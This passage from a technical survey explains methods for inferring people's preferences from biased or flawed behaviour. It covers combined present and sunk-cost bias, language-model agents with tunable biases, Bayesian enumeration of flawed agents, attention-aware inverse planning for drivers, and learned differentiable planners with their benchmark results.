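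Even when the strength of each bias is set separately, their combined effect may not be the sum of their individual effects. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) models agents with both *present bias* and *sunk-cost bias*. Present bias multiplies the cost of an agent's next step by a factor b. Sunk-cost bias is a reluctance to give up after spending time or money, modeled as an imagined penalty for quitting equal to a fraction λ of the cost already incurred.

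In the first example, a yoga class takes 10 units of effort and brings a reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 at the class, and a deluxe membership costs 4 now and nothing later. In the second example, a student has four weeks to finish three projects for a reward of 17.5. Finishing one project in a week takes 4 units of effort, and finishing two takes 10. In both examples b is 2, and λ is ½ in the gym example and ¾ in the course example. The numbers below are true payoffs, without the imagined penalties.

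| Agent | Gym | Course |
|---|---|---|
| No flaws | Buys basic and attends: 6 | One project in each of three weeks: 5.5 |
| Present bias, naive | Buys basic and never goes: −1 | Does one project and drops out: −4 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Buys nothing: 0 | One project in each of three weeks: 5.5 |
| Both biases, naive | Buys basic and never goes: −1 | Leaves two projects to the last week: 3.5 |
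| Both biases, sophisticated | Buys deluxe and attends: 5 | Doesn't take the course: 0 |

At the gym, sunk-cost bias almost cancels present bias. The sophisticated agent with both biases pays extra for the deluxe membership because it predicts that it will then go to the class to avoid wasting the money, and it does go. In the course, sunk-cost bias does harm. A sophisticated agent with only present bias predicts that it would drop out if it left two projects to the end, so it spreads out the work. An agent that also has sunk-cost bias predicts that it would push through an exhausting last week, so it decides that the course isn't worth starting.

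The table also includes flaws that don't show up in behavior. In the course example, the sophisticated agent with present bias behaves exactly like a perfect planner. In the gym example, the two naive agents behave the same way, though only one has sunk-cost bias. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, more generally, an agent that foresees its sunk-cost bias but not its present bias always behaves like one that foresees neither.

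Simulating combinations of biases can also take a lot of computation. An agent with sunk-cost bias chooses differently depending on what it has already spent, so an agent that foresees this bias has to work out its later choices for every amount it might have spent. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding the path of an agent that foresees both of its biases is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The calculation is manageable if the costs are small whole numbers.

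Even a single flaw can produce exactly the same behavior as a different one. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that a discount factor is equivalent to a belief about risk. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step makes the same choices as a perfectly patient agent that believes each step carries a 10 percent chance of losing all future rewards. Observing their choices can't distinguish the two agents, but they need different help. If the danger is imaginary, a good assistant would reassure the second agent, while the first has no false belief to correct.

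Hyperbolic discounting also has a double of this kind, though a less exact one. If the patient agent doesn't know the risk per step, and considers small risks more likely than large ones in a particular way, its average chance of still collecting a reward after d steps is exactly 1 / (1 + kd). At the start of the road, it therefore values the cafe and the donut exactly as the hyperbolic agent does. But *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a rule for updating the agent's risk estimate, under which the estimate should fall after each safe step. With k = 1, after four safe steps the agent puts its chance of collecting the cafe's reward at 5 in 7. The cafe is then worth 7.14 to it, against 6 for the donut, so it walks on. It would change its mind as the hyperbolic agent does only if it ignored the evidence from every safe step.

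### Language models as demonstrators

All the agents so far choose among a few acts in a small world. A designer who wants a demonstrator that writes, argues or answers questions may use a language model instead. Designers commonly describe a character in words and hope that the right weaknesses follow. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, tested this with the *framing effect*, people's tendency to respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes. Their agents compared two programs for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 and the other would let 400 die, which is the same outcome. Trained economists tend to be less prone to framing, so an agent playing an economics professor should have been less affected than one playing a pharmacist. With one of the four language models, the professor was more affected, and only one model passed both simple checks.

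Their toolkit, CoBRA, replaces the description with a number. It puts the agent through a classic psychology experiment in the form of multiple-choice questions, where each question has five answers scored from 4 (most biased) to 0 (least biased). The average score, weighted by how likely the agent is to give each answer, is its bias index. If the designer asks for 2.6 and the agent scores 2.0, the toolkit adjusts the agent and measures again. It can do so in three ways:

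- **Instructions.** The prompt tells the model to act as if it had the bias at, say, 60 percent strength.
- **Activations.** The toolkit compares the model's internal activity when told to show the bias, when told not to, and when told neither. This yields a direction in the activity that corresponds to the bias, and the toolkit adds more or less of it while the model runs.
- **Weights.** The toolkit trains one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then adds some multiple of the difference between them to the original model.

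Instructions gave the widest range on average, about 2.6 points out of 4. The other two methods covered about 2 points but had smaller jumps between neighboring settings. *CBMAS* (2026), which also adjusts biases through activations, looks for tipping points at which a model's preferred answer flips. An agent's behavior may therefore change abruptly even when the bias is adjusted gradually.

CoBRA includes two experiments for each of its four biases, so that Liu and colleagues could set the strength of a bias with one and check it with the other. They set the framing effect using questions about insurance and tested it with the disease question, for ten characters. Settings that produced more bias in the first experiment also did so in the second, with a rank correlation above 0.96. In a task without multiple-choice answers, agents read up to 15 gloomy social media posts and then wrote their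 own. Agents with a stronger tendency to follow the crowd wrote gloomier posts. Control was weaker in a logic puzzle used to measure confirmation bias, where the correlation between setting and behavior averaged between 0.43 and 0.75, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues adjust only one bias at a time, so they have not tested the kind of interaction that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

The index measures behavior, not its cause. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) warns that a model may show a bias by matching patterns in text without reproducing the mental process that causes it in people. In that study, people's bias toward the status quo didn't change after a more complex conversation, but most models told to act like humans failed to reproduce this result. A designer who matches the average strength of a bias may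 still get the wrong behavior under new conditions.

Language models also introduce flaws that nobody designed. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews research in which models playing users slipped back into the assistant role, writing long, polite explanations and cooperating more than real users do. In a preference learner's training population, this would be an extra flaw shared by every demonstrator, with no parameter to control its strength and no place in the planned mix of flaws.

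The larger loss is that CoBRA has no written reward function, which the designer of a grid agent can use to identify the agent's mistakes. CoBRA records the strength of a bias but not the agent's goal. This matters little in the disease question, because both programs have the same outcome, so a strong preference for either is an error whatever the agent wants. But in the test for excessive trust in authority, an expert makes a claim, such as that cryptocurrencies are a scam, and the agent says how far it agrees. An agent that agrees completely gets the top score for bias, whether it deferred to the expert or already held that opinion.

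A designer can write a goal into the prompt, but nothing guarantees that the model will pursue only that goal. Comparing the agent with a copy whose bias is at its lowest setting would show which answers the setting changed, but not whether the copy's answers matched the agent's preferences. A learner trained on such agents would therefore have no reliable ground truth for the preferences it is supposed to infer.

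## Inferring preferences by comparing listed types of flawed agent

The agents in grid worlds have written reward functions, so a learner can run the agents and compare their behavior with a person's. Evans and colleagues built a learner that does this. For each possible agent on a list, it calculates how likely that agent was to take the observed walk and adjusts the agent's probability accordingly.

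### Scoring every agent on the list

Each agent θ is one combination of the five items described earlier: beliefs, rewards, type, discount rate and random error. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | walk) ∝ P(walk | θ) · P(θ)

The learner computes the likelihood P(walk | θ) by running the agent's planner and multiplying the probabilities of the observed steps. For the prior P(θ), Evans and colleagues make every value within a fixed range equally likely and treat the five items as independent, so an agent that loves donuts is no more likely than any other to discount steeply. They then divide each range into a grid of values, which gives a finite list of agents that a program works through in full. To judge whether the person prefers the cafe to donuts, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the agents with that preference, whatever their other items are.

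This method involves no training. Its answer is exact for the given list and prior, and a learner trained on examples of the same agents can at best approximate it.

A much shorter list can show the calculation. Suppose a person stands three steps from a donut shop. A road in the other direction passes a second branch of the same shop after four steps and reaches a vegetarian cafe after six. The person takes the road and goes into the second branch. This is puzzling because someone who wanted a donut could have had one sooner at the nearer branch.

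The list has fifteen agents, one for each combination of cafe value (4, 8, 12, 16 or 20) and type (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated). The naive and sophisticated agents have k = 1. All fifteen value a donut at 6 and prefer the nearer of the two branches, all else being equal. Each agent decides which way to set out and whether to go in at the second branch, and gets each decision wrong 10 percent of the time.

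A naive agent that values the cafe at 12 sets out for it, because from the start the cafe is worth 12/7 = 1.71 and the nearer donut 6/4 = 1.50. At the door of the second branch, the donut is worth 6 and the cafe only 12/3 = 4, so the agent goes in. The likelihood of the whole walk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both for this agent and for the naive agent that values the cafe at 16. Each of the other thirteen agents would have to make exactly one mistake to take the same walk, so its likelihood for them is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

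The combined probability of those two naive agents rises from 13 to 58 percent. The probability that the person prefers the cafe rises from 80 to 90 percent, even though the person ate a donut. If agents make mistakes only 2 percent of the time, these two probabilities become 88 and 97 percent.

A learner whose list contained only the five non-discounting agents would learn nothing about the cafe from this walk, because the walk includes one mistake under each of the five. If it also had to estimate the rate of mistakes, it would infer that the person makes many.

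### The direct route and the detour

The walk in this example has the same shape as the first of Evans and colleagues' restaurant episodes, and inference with their full model gives a similar result. Either the agent's choices are very random or the agent is naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than a donut, since it set out for the cafe, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. In the small example with k = 1, that puts the cafe's value between 10.5 and 18.

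In the second episode, the agent takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the second branch. A sophisticated agent would do this to escape temptation. If the longer route takes seven steps and k = 1, the cafe must be worth between 12 and 18. Below 12 the agent would settle for the nearer donut shop, and above 18 it could take the direct road without giving in. With k = 2, the range is about 13 to 30. The learner therefore can't determine the cafe's value separately from the discount rate. Evans and colleagues found the same in their model, where the detour is most probable when the cafe's value and the discount rate are in balance.

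Evans and colleagues next suppose that the noodle shop, which is on the longer route, is closed and that the learner doesn't know whether the agent knew this. The agent may have set out for noodles, not for the cafe. If it was fairly sure that the shop was open, the walk is most probable when it valued noodles highly. If it knew that the shop was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much it valued noodles, because that wouldn't have affected its route.

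If the person wanted noodles, the detour is also much weaker evidence that they like the cafe, which may just have been the nearest place still open. The two explanations call for different help. Someone who avoids temptation might want a route that stays away from donuts, while someone who wanted noodles needs to know the opening hours.

### Two donuts and one cafe

Evans and colleagues then show the learner three episodes with the same agent, which eats donuts in two and takes the detour to the cafe in the other. A learner that allows only random error infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as a random error, so it also has to predict a lot of randomness in the agent's future choices. The full model instead assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to a preference for the cafe.

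That probability rises as the researchers make heavy noise less likely in the prior. As in the small example, an agent that prefers donuts has to take the detour by accident, and accidents are a worse explanation when they are rarer. But 0.59 is only slightly better than even. If the two restaurants' rewards had the same range, the learner started at about 0.5, and three episodes raised the probability by only 9 percentage points. A prior that favored some types of agent over others could have moved the result further in either direction.

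Evans and colleagues also consider an option the agent never takes. A person can promise to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days. Writing the comments brings a one-time penalty of 1 and a reward of R for each day that remains. Each day the promise goes unfulfilled brings a tiny penalty. The person promises at once and then does nothing for the other seven days.

A perfect planner would either write the comments promptly or not promise them at all. A learner that assumes perfect planning with random error therefore infers that helping the friend is worth little and that the person's choices are very noisy. A learner that also allows naive discounting infers a value that is low, but not as low, because steep discounting can explain part of the delay. With k = 1 and R = 0.6, for example, waiting until tomorrow halves the felt cost from 1 to 0.5 and gives up a reward that feels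 like only 0.3. The naive agent therefore puts off the comments every day, although the help would have brought 3.6 in total.

In another example, a hiker chooses a spectacular tall peak with a small risk of disaster over a safer short one. The flawed agent judges each peak by imagining a few random outcomes. If the risk is 1 percent and the agent imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them is a disaster. If the learner's list leaves out this type of agent, it can explain the choice only as a mistake or as a sign that the hiker finds the view worth the danger. Including the type adds the possibility that the hiker never imagined a disaster.

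### What human judges add

To test whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues showed people similar episodes. In the first study, 120 people rated four explanations of either the direct route or the detour on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the direct route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. The setup favored those answers, though, because participants knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen two episodes suggesting that it liked the cafe.

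The second study removed both aids and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 for the direct route and 40 for the detour. One person wrote of the donut shop that "the temptation was too much to fight", but false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations than temptation and also scored higher in the model. Temptation scores lower in the model because it explains the walks only for a narrow range of rewards. In the small example, only two of the five naive agents would take the walk. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations. This is a weak test, because the researchers sorted the answers into only four categories, one of which was "other".

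In the third study, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54 percent of them inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 percent and report a margin of error of 7 points, but the usual formula for a 95 percent margin gives about 14 points for 50 people. Either margin includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the cafe. It is good evidence that people don't simply count choices, because nearly all of them would then have said donuts.

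None of the three studies compared the answers with a known reward function. Evans and colleagues treat the judges as the standard, on the assumption that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. Agreement with the judges shows that the learner explains behavior roughly as people do, but people could be wrong. If everyone overestimates how often others give in to temptation, a learner that makes the same mistake will match the judges perfectly. *Learning Structured Preferences* similarly treats models of rational behavior as descriptions of what people assume when they interpret each other, not necessarily of how people behave.

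What counts as the true preference also matters. *What are biases anyway* distinguishes revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's actions by assuming full rationality, from stated preferences and from the person's internal judgments. The human judges were outside observers guessing at those internal judgments.

Their agreement still has some value. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't distinguish a planner from its mirror image by behavior alone, so it needs further assumptions. Evans and colleagues' list contains no agent that tries to minimize its own reward, which excludes the reversed pair before the learner sees any data. The judges' answers are evidence that people make similar exclusions. Evans and colleagues' two priorities for further work are to find a standard other than human judgment and to try more realistic situations.

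### Drivers who overlook things

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, by Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, addresses the second priority without relying on human judges. It infers the biases of simulated drivers, which are tendencies to notice or ignore certain kinds of object. The researchers built these biases in, so they can compare each estimate with the actual bias.

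The simulated drivers plan with a *construal*, a simplified picture of the situation that includes only some of its objects. The idea comes from research on human planning. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested it on 825 people who navigated mazes with obstacles. The theory predicted which obstacles people paid attention to on all nine measures, and did so more consistently than rival theories.

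A driver chooses a construal C at the start of each drive, with a probability that depends on three things:

P(C) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H_λ(s, C))

V(s, π_C) is the reward the driver would actually get by planning perfectly within the simplified picture. |C| is the number of objects in the picture, each of which takes a little attention. H_λ is the bias, which adds a weight λ for each object of a given kind. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice tends to leave ice out of the picture.

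Banerjee and colleagues first used a small grid world in which the reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting a parked car and −10 for hitting a traffic cone. A car on ice slips sideways 40 percent of the time. In one scene, a perfect planner avoids two patches of ice. A driver with an ice weight of −10 drives over the first patch but not the second, and one with a weight of −100 drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

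The learner has to work back from the drives to the weights. It can't observe the construal, so it adds up over every possible one:

P(drive | λ) = Σ P(drive | C) · P(C | λ)

It then searches for the weights that make the observed drives most probable. Like Evans and colleagues' learner, it goes through a complete list, but of construals instead of agents. It uses no prior over the weights, so it produces a single best estimate rather than a probability for each possibility.

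The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the learner 125 drives from each. It recovered the weights for ice and cones well but had trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver with a strong tendency to ignore them usually takes them into account, so the bias hardly affects the driving and the learner has little evidence of it.

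They also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice as one who likes it. They gave the IRL learner the true rewards and let it adjust the discount factor, the amount of random error, and two added bonuses, one for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. The best-fitting simulated driver was noisier than the real one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The real driver used two patches of ice between cones about equally, but the simulated one used the first and mostly avoided the second. An IRL learner that could reward any act on any square could fit the drives better, but it would still represent an oversight as a preference.

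### From a grid to traffic

The computation needed for exact enumeration grows quickly. In the restaurant world, three kinds of restaurant with two rewards each, two beliefs, a discount rate and a noise setting make ten quantities. With ten values for each, the list would have 10 billion agents of every type, and the learner would need to solve a planning problem for each one. The planning problems also grow exponentially. Rawat and Rust explain that a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has N^d states, and that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when the state is continuous.

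For more realistic driving, Banerjee and colleagues simulated ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They picked scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merging onto a highway. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning drove the main car.

With that policy, the researchers don't have to plan again for every construal. To simulate a driver who has noticed only one other vehicle, they hide the rest from the policy and let it drive. In a highway scene, the car drives almost normally when it can see only the vehicle it has to pass. When it can see only an irrelevant vehicle behind it, it heads straight for its goal and crashes.

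The three biases in this experiment concern where another vehicle is relative to the driver's heading, which way that vehicle is pointing, and whether the two are moving toward each other. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights and gave the learner 80 nine-second drives from each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The learner recovered the weights reliably from this amount, which was about the least it needed in tests with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving. Calculating the value of 166 construals took an hour on one graphics processor, and inferring the weights from one set of drives took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

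These times depend on a severe simplification. Each simulated driver notices exactly one other vehicle, so a scene with 15 vehicles has only 15 construals, rather than the 32,768 it would have if drivers could notice any combination. Drivers also keep the same construal for the whole drive, even if a new hazard appears.

The larger limitation is that the learner already knows the reward function. Evans and colleagues infer preferences and flaws together in a tiny world. Banerjee and colleagues infer only flaws, though in a much larger world, and leave joint inference to future work. They also haven't tested the method on human drivers. Their learner assumes exactly the kind of planner that produced the simulated drives, an advantage it wouldn't have with people.

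The designer also has to write the list of agent types. Shah and colleagues class Evans and colleagues' method among those that correct for particular biases, which the designer has to know about in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The language model proposes a model of the agent, which the system uses to infer what the agent believes or wants. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds more mental variables or looks at more of the agent's past behavior. AutoToM outperformed earlier methods and large reasoning models on five benchmarks. The designer no longer has to list every flaw by hand, but the explanations considered now depend on what the language model proposes.

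## Learning how a demonstrator plans from examples

A designer who can't list every flaw could have a program learn from examples how a demonstrator plans. Shah and colleagues ran the first large test of this idea, on thousands of simulated demonstrators whose flaws were not given to the learner. They were also wary of listing flaws, because correcting for one that a person doesn't have can lead to arbitrarily bad inferences.

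### What the learner may assume

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't infer a demonstrator's preferences if the planner can be any function, so Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption is hard to state exactly because, as the paper's first author, Rohin Shah, pointed out in a podcast interview with Filan (2020), "follow this policy in this room and that policy in that one" is technically a single planner. The planner also has to be simple, which in practice meant using one neural network for every task and penalizing large weights. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, because people may well have special habits for different kinds of task.

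Using a single planner for all tasks does not rule out the reversed pair, so the learner must also either assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal or know the true rewards in some of the tasks.

Rewards can be known even when the demonstrators are people. Filan mentions a method from economics experiments, paying participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so under standard expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one, however much the person values the prize.

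### A planner made of adjustable numbers

To learn a planner, the program needs one it can adjust a little at a time. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built one from the parts of an ordinary image-recognition network. Value iteration updates each square's value from the values of the squares around it. Similarly, a *convolution*, the basic operation in such networks, moves a small window of weights across an image and, at each position, multiplies each number under the window by its weight and adds up the results.

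If the image is a map of the grid and the weights are the discounted probabilities of landing on each neighboring square, the sum is the value of one action. The network has one window for each action, keeps the highest result for each square, and feeds the new values back in for another sweep.

A network's weights can encode a demonstrator's flaw. If a move to the right works 80 percent of the time and slides up or down with a 10 percent chance each, the window for "right" holds 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 before discounting. An overconfident demonstrator might plan as if these probabilities were 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015, and a network with those weights would make the same plans.

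The program learns the network's weights by *gradient descent*. It compares the network's policy with the demonstrator's, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the mismatch, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. A planner that can be trained this way is called a *differentiable planner*.

Shah and colleagues used a version that makes only ten sweeps. Values spread about one square per sweep, so on a grid 14 squares wide the network can miss a reward on the far side. Tamar and colleagues avoided this by making the number of sweeps proportional to the grid's size. Shah told Filan that his network probably couldn't reproduce optimal planning exactly. He had once worked out the necessary weights by hand, found that the network needed another layer for processing the rewards, and saw learning improve when he added it.

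Moves also worked the same way on every grid. The network could therefore learn the demonstrator's mistaken model of those moves, but it had no reason to learn how the demonstrator would misjudge moves that worked differently. For example, a planner fitted to overconfident walkers on dry ground wouldn't necessarily predict how they would walk on ice.

### Fitting the planner and fitting the rewards

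Call the network f, its weights θ, the world w, the rewards r and the demonstrator's policy π. The mismatch L is large when the network gives a low probability to acts that the demonstrator takes. Shah and colleagues use gradient descent in two ways:

- **Fit the planner:** hold r fixed and change θ to reduce L(f_θ(w, r), π).
- **Fit the rewards:** hold θ fixed and change r to reduce L(f_θ(w, r), π).

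In the rug world, the program might start by assigning an arbitrary reward to each square. If the planner would cross the rug but the person walks around it, the program lowers the rewards on the rug's squares until the planner goes around it too.

*Algorithm 1* requires known rewards for some tasks. It fits the planner on those tasks, freezes the planner's weights, and then fits the rewards in the remaining tasks.

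*Algorithm 2* has no known rewards and relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal:

1. Generate random grids and rewards, and run an optimal agent on them.
2. Fit the planner to these simulated optimal agents.
3. Use that planner to fit rewards to the observed demonstrator's behavior.
4. Starting from these weights and rewards, adjust both together to match the behavior better.

Only the planner's starting point reflects the assumption of near-optimal behavior. The program can still change the planner to match systematic mistakes, but the planner starts far from one that seeks the worst outcome. Filan objected that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental settings, such as training length and step size. He suggested penalizing the distance from the optimal planner's weights instead. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control and said he had used the first approach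 that occurred to him.

Algorithm 2 therefore has a training population of its own, in which no demonstrator has a flaw.

### Twelve kinds of demonstrator

Shah and colleagues generated random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. They used six types of demonstrator: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version that chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve demonstrators. The learner saw the demonstrator's whole policy on each grid, not just a single path.

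Every run used 8,000 of these policies. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 and inferred them for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no rewards, but simulated another 7,000 policies from optimal agents to set its starting point. The results for each experiment are averages over ten random seeds.

For comparison, they trained the same network on simulated agents that were either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, froze it, and used it to infer the rewards of all twelve types. These two learners assume a planner instead of learning the demonstrator's own. Because all the learners use the same network, any difference in their scores comes from the examples they learned planning from.

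To score a learner, the researchers planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Demonstrator | Assumes optimal | Assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
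| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Noisy optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** |

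On average, both algorithms that learn the demonstrator's planner beat both that assume one. The worst results come from assuming that a noisy demonstrator is optimal, because the learner then treats random steps as deliberate. A learner that made this assumption earned only 8.5 percent when random error was the demonstrator's only flaw.

Learning about systematic flaws helped less than the averages suggest. Across the six types without noise, the learner that assumed optimality averaged 86.6 percent, as did Algorithm 1, while Algorithm 2 averaged 87.0. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a flawed demonstrator usually still ends up at the best square, so a learner that assumes optimality can find it too. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding that one square. A flaw that makes the demonstrator take a strange route there therefore has little effect on the learner's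 score in this test.

A learner given only whether the demonstrator was noisy, which then assumed Boltzmann-rationality if it was and optimality if it wasn't, would average 85.7 percent over the twelve types, just below Algorithm 2. Algorithm 1 does better than this learner mainly because it scores above 98 percent on the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents. Over the other ten types, Algorithm 1 averages 87.7 percent and this learner averages 87.6. The best evidence for learning a systematic flaw therefore comes from hyperbolic discounting combined with noise.

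Knowing the rewards in 7,000 tasks also helped less than Shah had expected. Algorithm 2 beat Algorithm 1 on six of the twelve types, even though it wasn't given any rewards. Unlike Algorithm 1, it started from a model of an optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues think this explains the result, since most of the demonstrators were close to optimal.

### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

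Without the simulated optimal agents, Algorithm 2's performance fell to about the level of random rewards, which would score about zero because the grids contained both good and bad squares. Its average score was 2.6 percent when it adjusted an untrained planner and the rewards together, and −3.9 percent when it adjusted them in turn.

The same untrained version, which had no simulated start, was the best at predicting behavior for all twelve types of demonstrator. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards, moved the walls, and tested how often each learner's planner and rewards together predicted the demonstrator's next action. For optimal demonstrators, the untrained version was right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for the version with the simulated start.

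Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this result. Someone who judged these learners by their predictions would pick the one whose inferred rewards are nearly worthless. With real people, predictions are often all a researcher can check.

### The cost of a learned planner

To test how much the network's imprecision mattered, Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact version of value iteration, smoothed to make it differentiable, that assumed an optimal demonstrator. When the demonstrator was optimal, planning with the inferred rewards achieved 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9 percent for Algorithm 1 and 88.5 percent for Algorithm 2.

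The exact planner also beat both algorithms on all five types with a systematic flaw and no noise, although its assumption about them was wrong. On overconfident agents, for example, it scored 97.5 percent, while the algorithms scored 82.1 and 86.7. With noisy demonstrators it did as badly as the network that assumed optimality, scoring 8.7 percent on noisy optimal agents. That lowered its average over all twelve types to 71.9 percent, well below the averages of both algorithms. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that models Boltzmann noise, which would have been a stronger baseline.

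Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the benefit was much smaller than the loss from using an imprecise network. They recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on known biases, at least until differentiable planners improved. By the time of his interview with Filan, Shah mostly agreed that a Boltzmann model is a reasonable default when nobody knows what a person's biases are, but he still expected it to treat systematic errors as preferences.

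### One flaw at a time

All 8,000 demonstrators in a run had the same flaw at the same strength. For instance, Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 myopic agents and then inferred the rewards of 1,000 more. The experiment didn't test a mix of flaws, so the algorithm never had to identify which flaw a new demonstrator had.

The network's design also makes it hard to learn from a mix of demonstrators. It takes a world and a reward function and outputs one policy, with no input for the kind of person who is acting. Suppose that 25 percent of the people who don't mind the rug imagine a cupboard in their way and walk around it, while the other 75 percent walk straight across. The network can at best represent this group as a single walker who goes around 25 percent of the time. It would therefore model a consistent false belief in some people as random error in everyone. If it were then given data from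 someone who went around on every walk, it would fit that behavior better by lowering the rug's reward.

Shah and colleagues suggested extending their work by learning a prior over planners from many demonstrators and by inferring the demonstrator's beliefs, perhaps with networks like those of Rabinowitz and colleagues.

### Learning a prior over goals

The method they proposed for learning that prior was *meta-learning*, which trains a program on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Researchers were already applying it to IRL. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for good starting weights for a reward network. From the starting weights θ, the program takes a small step toward explaining a few demonstrations of one task:

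φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here φ are the adapted weights, α is the size of the step, and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the mismatch grows fastest. The program then tests φ on other demonstrations of the same task and adjusts θ to improve the result. After many tasks, the network can quickly reach a suitable reward function from θ. In simple cases, this adaptation is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with a prior centered on θ, which helps explain why the starting point mattered so much in Algorithm 2.

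Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to find a place or object, or move an object from one place to another. They trained the method on 1,004 tasks, then gave it five demonstrations of each new task. In new houses, the rewards it inferred led to success 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for a network trained from scratch on the same five demonstrations. Ordinary pretraining on all the tasks did worse than training from scratch, at 73.3 percent.

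This prior covers goals but not planners, because Xu and colleagues assume that every demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Other meta-learned IRL methods also learn how tasks vary. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can infer the rewards in a new but similar task from a single demonstration. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes methods of this kind as learning a hidden variable that stands for the task, and assumes that an expert demonstrates each task. If the demonstrators had different flaws, nothing in the setup would make the variable represent the flaw separately from the goal.

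### A prior over habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, come closer to a prior over ways of behaving, though they get it from a formula instead of from examples of flawed agents. They give each complete policy a probability that rises with its expected total reward J(π):

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

The usual Boltzmann model treats each choice as an independent random draw. Suppose someone who wants to reach the office quickly takes the longer route A four days in a row instead of the shorter route B. If the goal is known, the usual model still predicts route B on the fifth day. In a model where the person randomly chooses a policy instead of each action, the four trips are evidence of a habit, so the model predicts route A.

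The difference would also affect reward inference. In the earlier rug example, the learner's belief that the person disliked the rug rose from 65 percent after one detour to 99 percent after three. If the person instead chooses a policy for the first move once, with β = 1, and keeps to it, repeating the detour can't raise that belief above 65 percent. The learner would still lean toward the wrong answer about someone who imagines a cupboard, but it wouldn't become nearly certain.

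Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes, and it predicted their moves far better than the usual Boltzmann model and about as well as a network trained on much more human data. But the players' goal was known, and the researchers left inferring rewards to later work. They also used a prior under which people are usually close to optimal, so the model would adapt poorly to someone with a severe flaw.

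### Leaving out the planner

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor to Algorithm 1, trains a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, without learning a planner. Like Algorithm 1, it needs examples of behavior with the true rewards attached. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's predictions and the true rewards.

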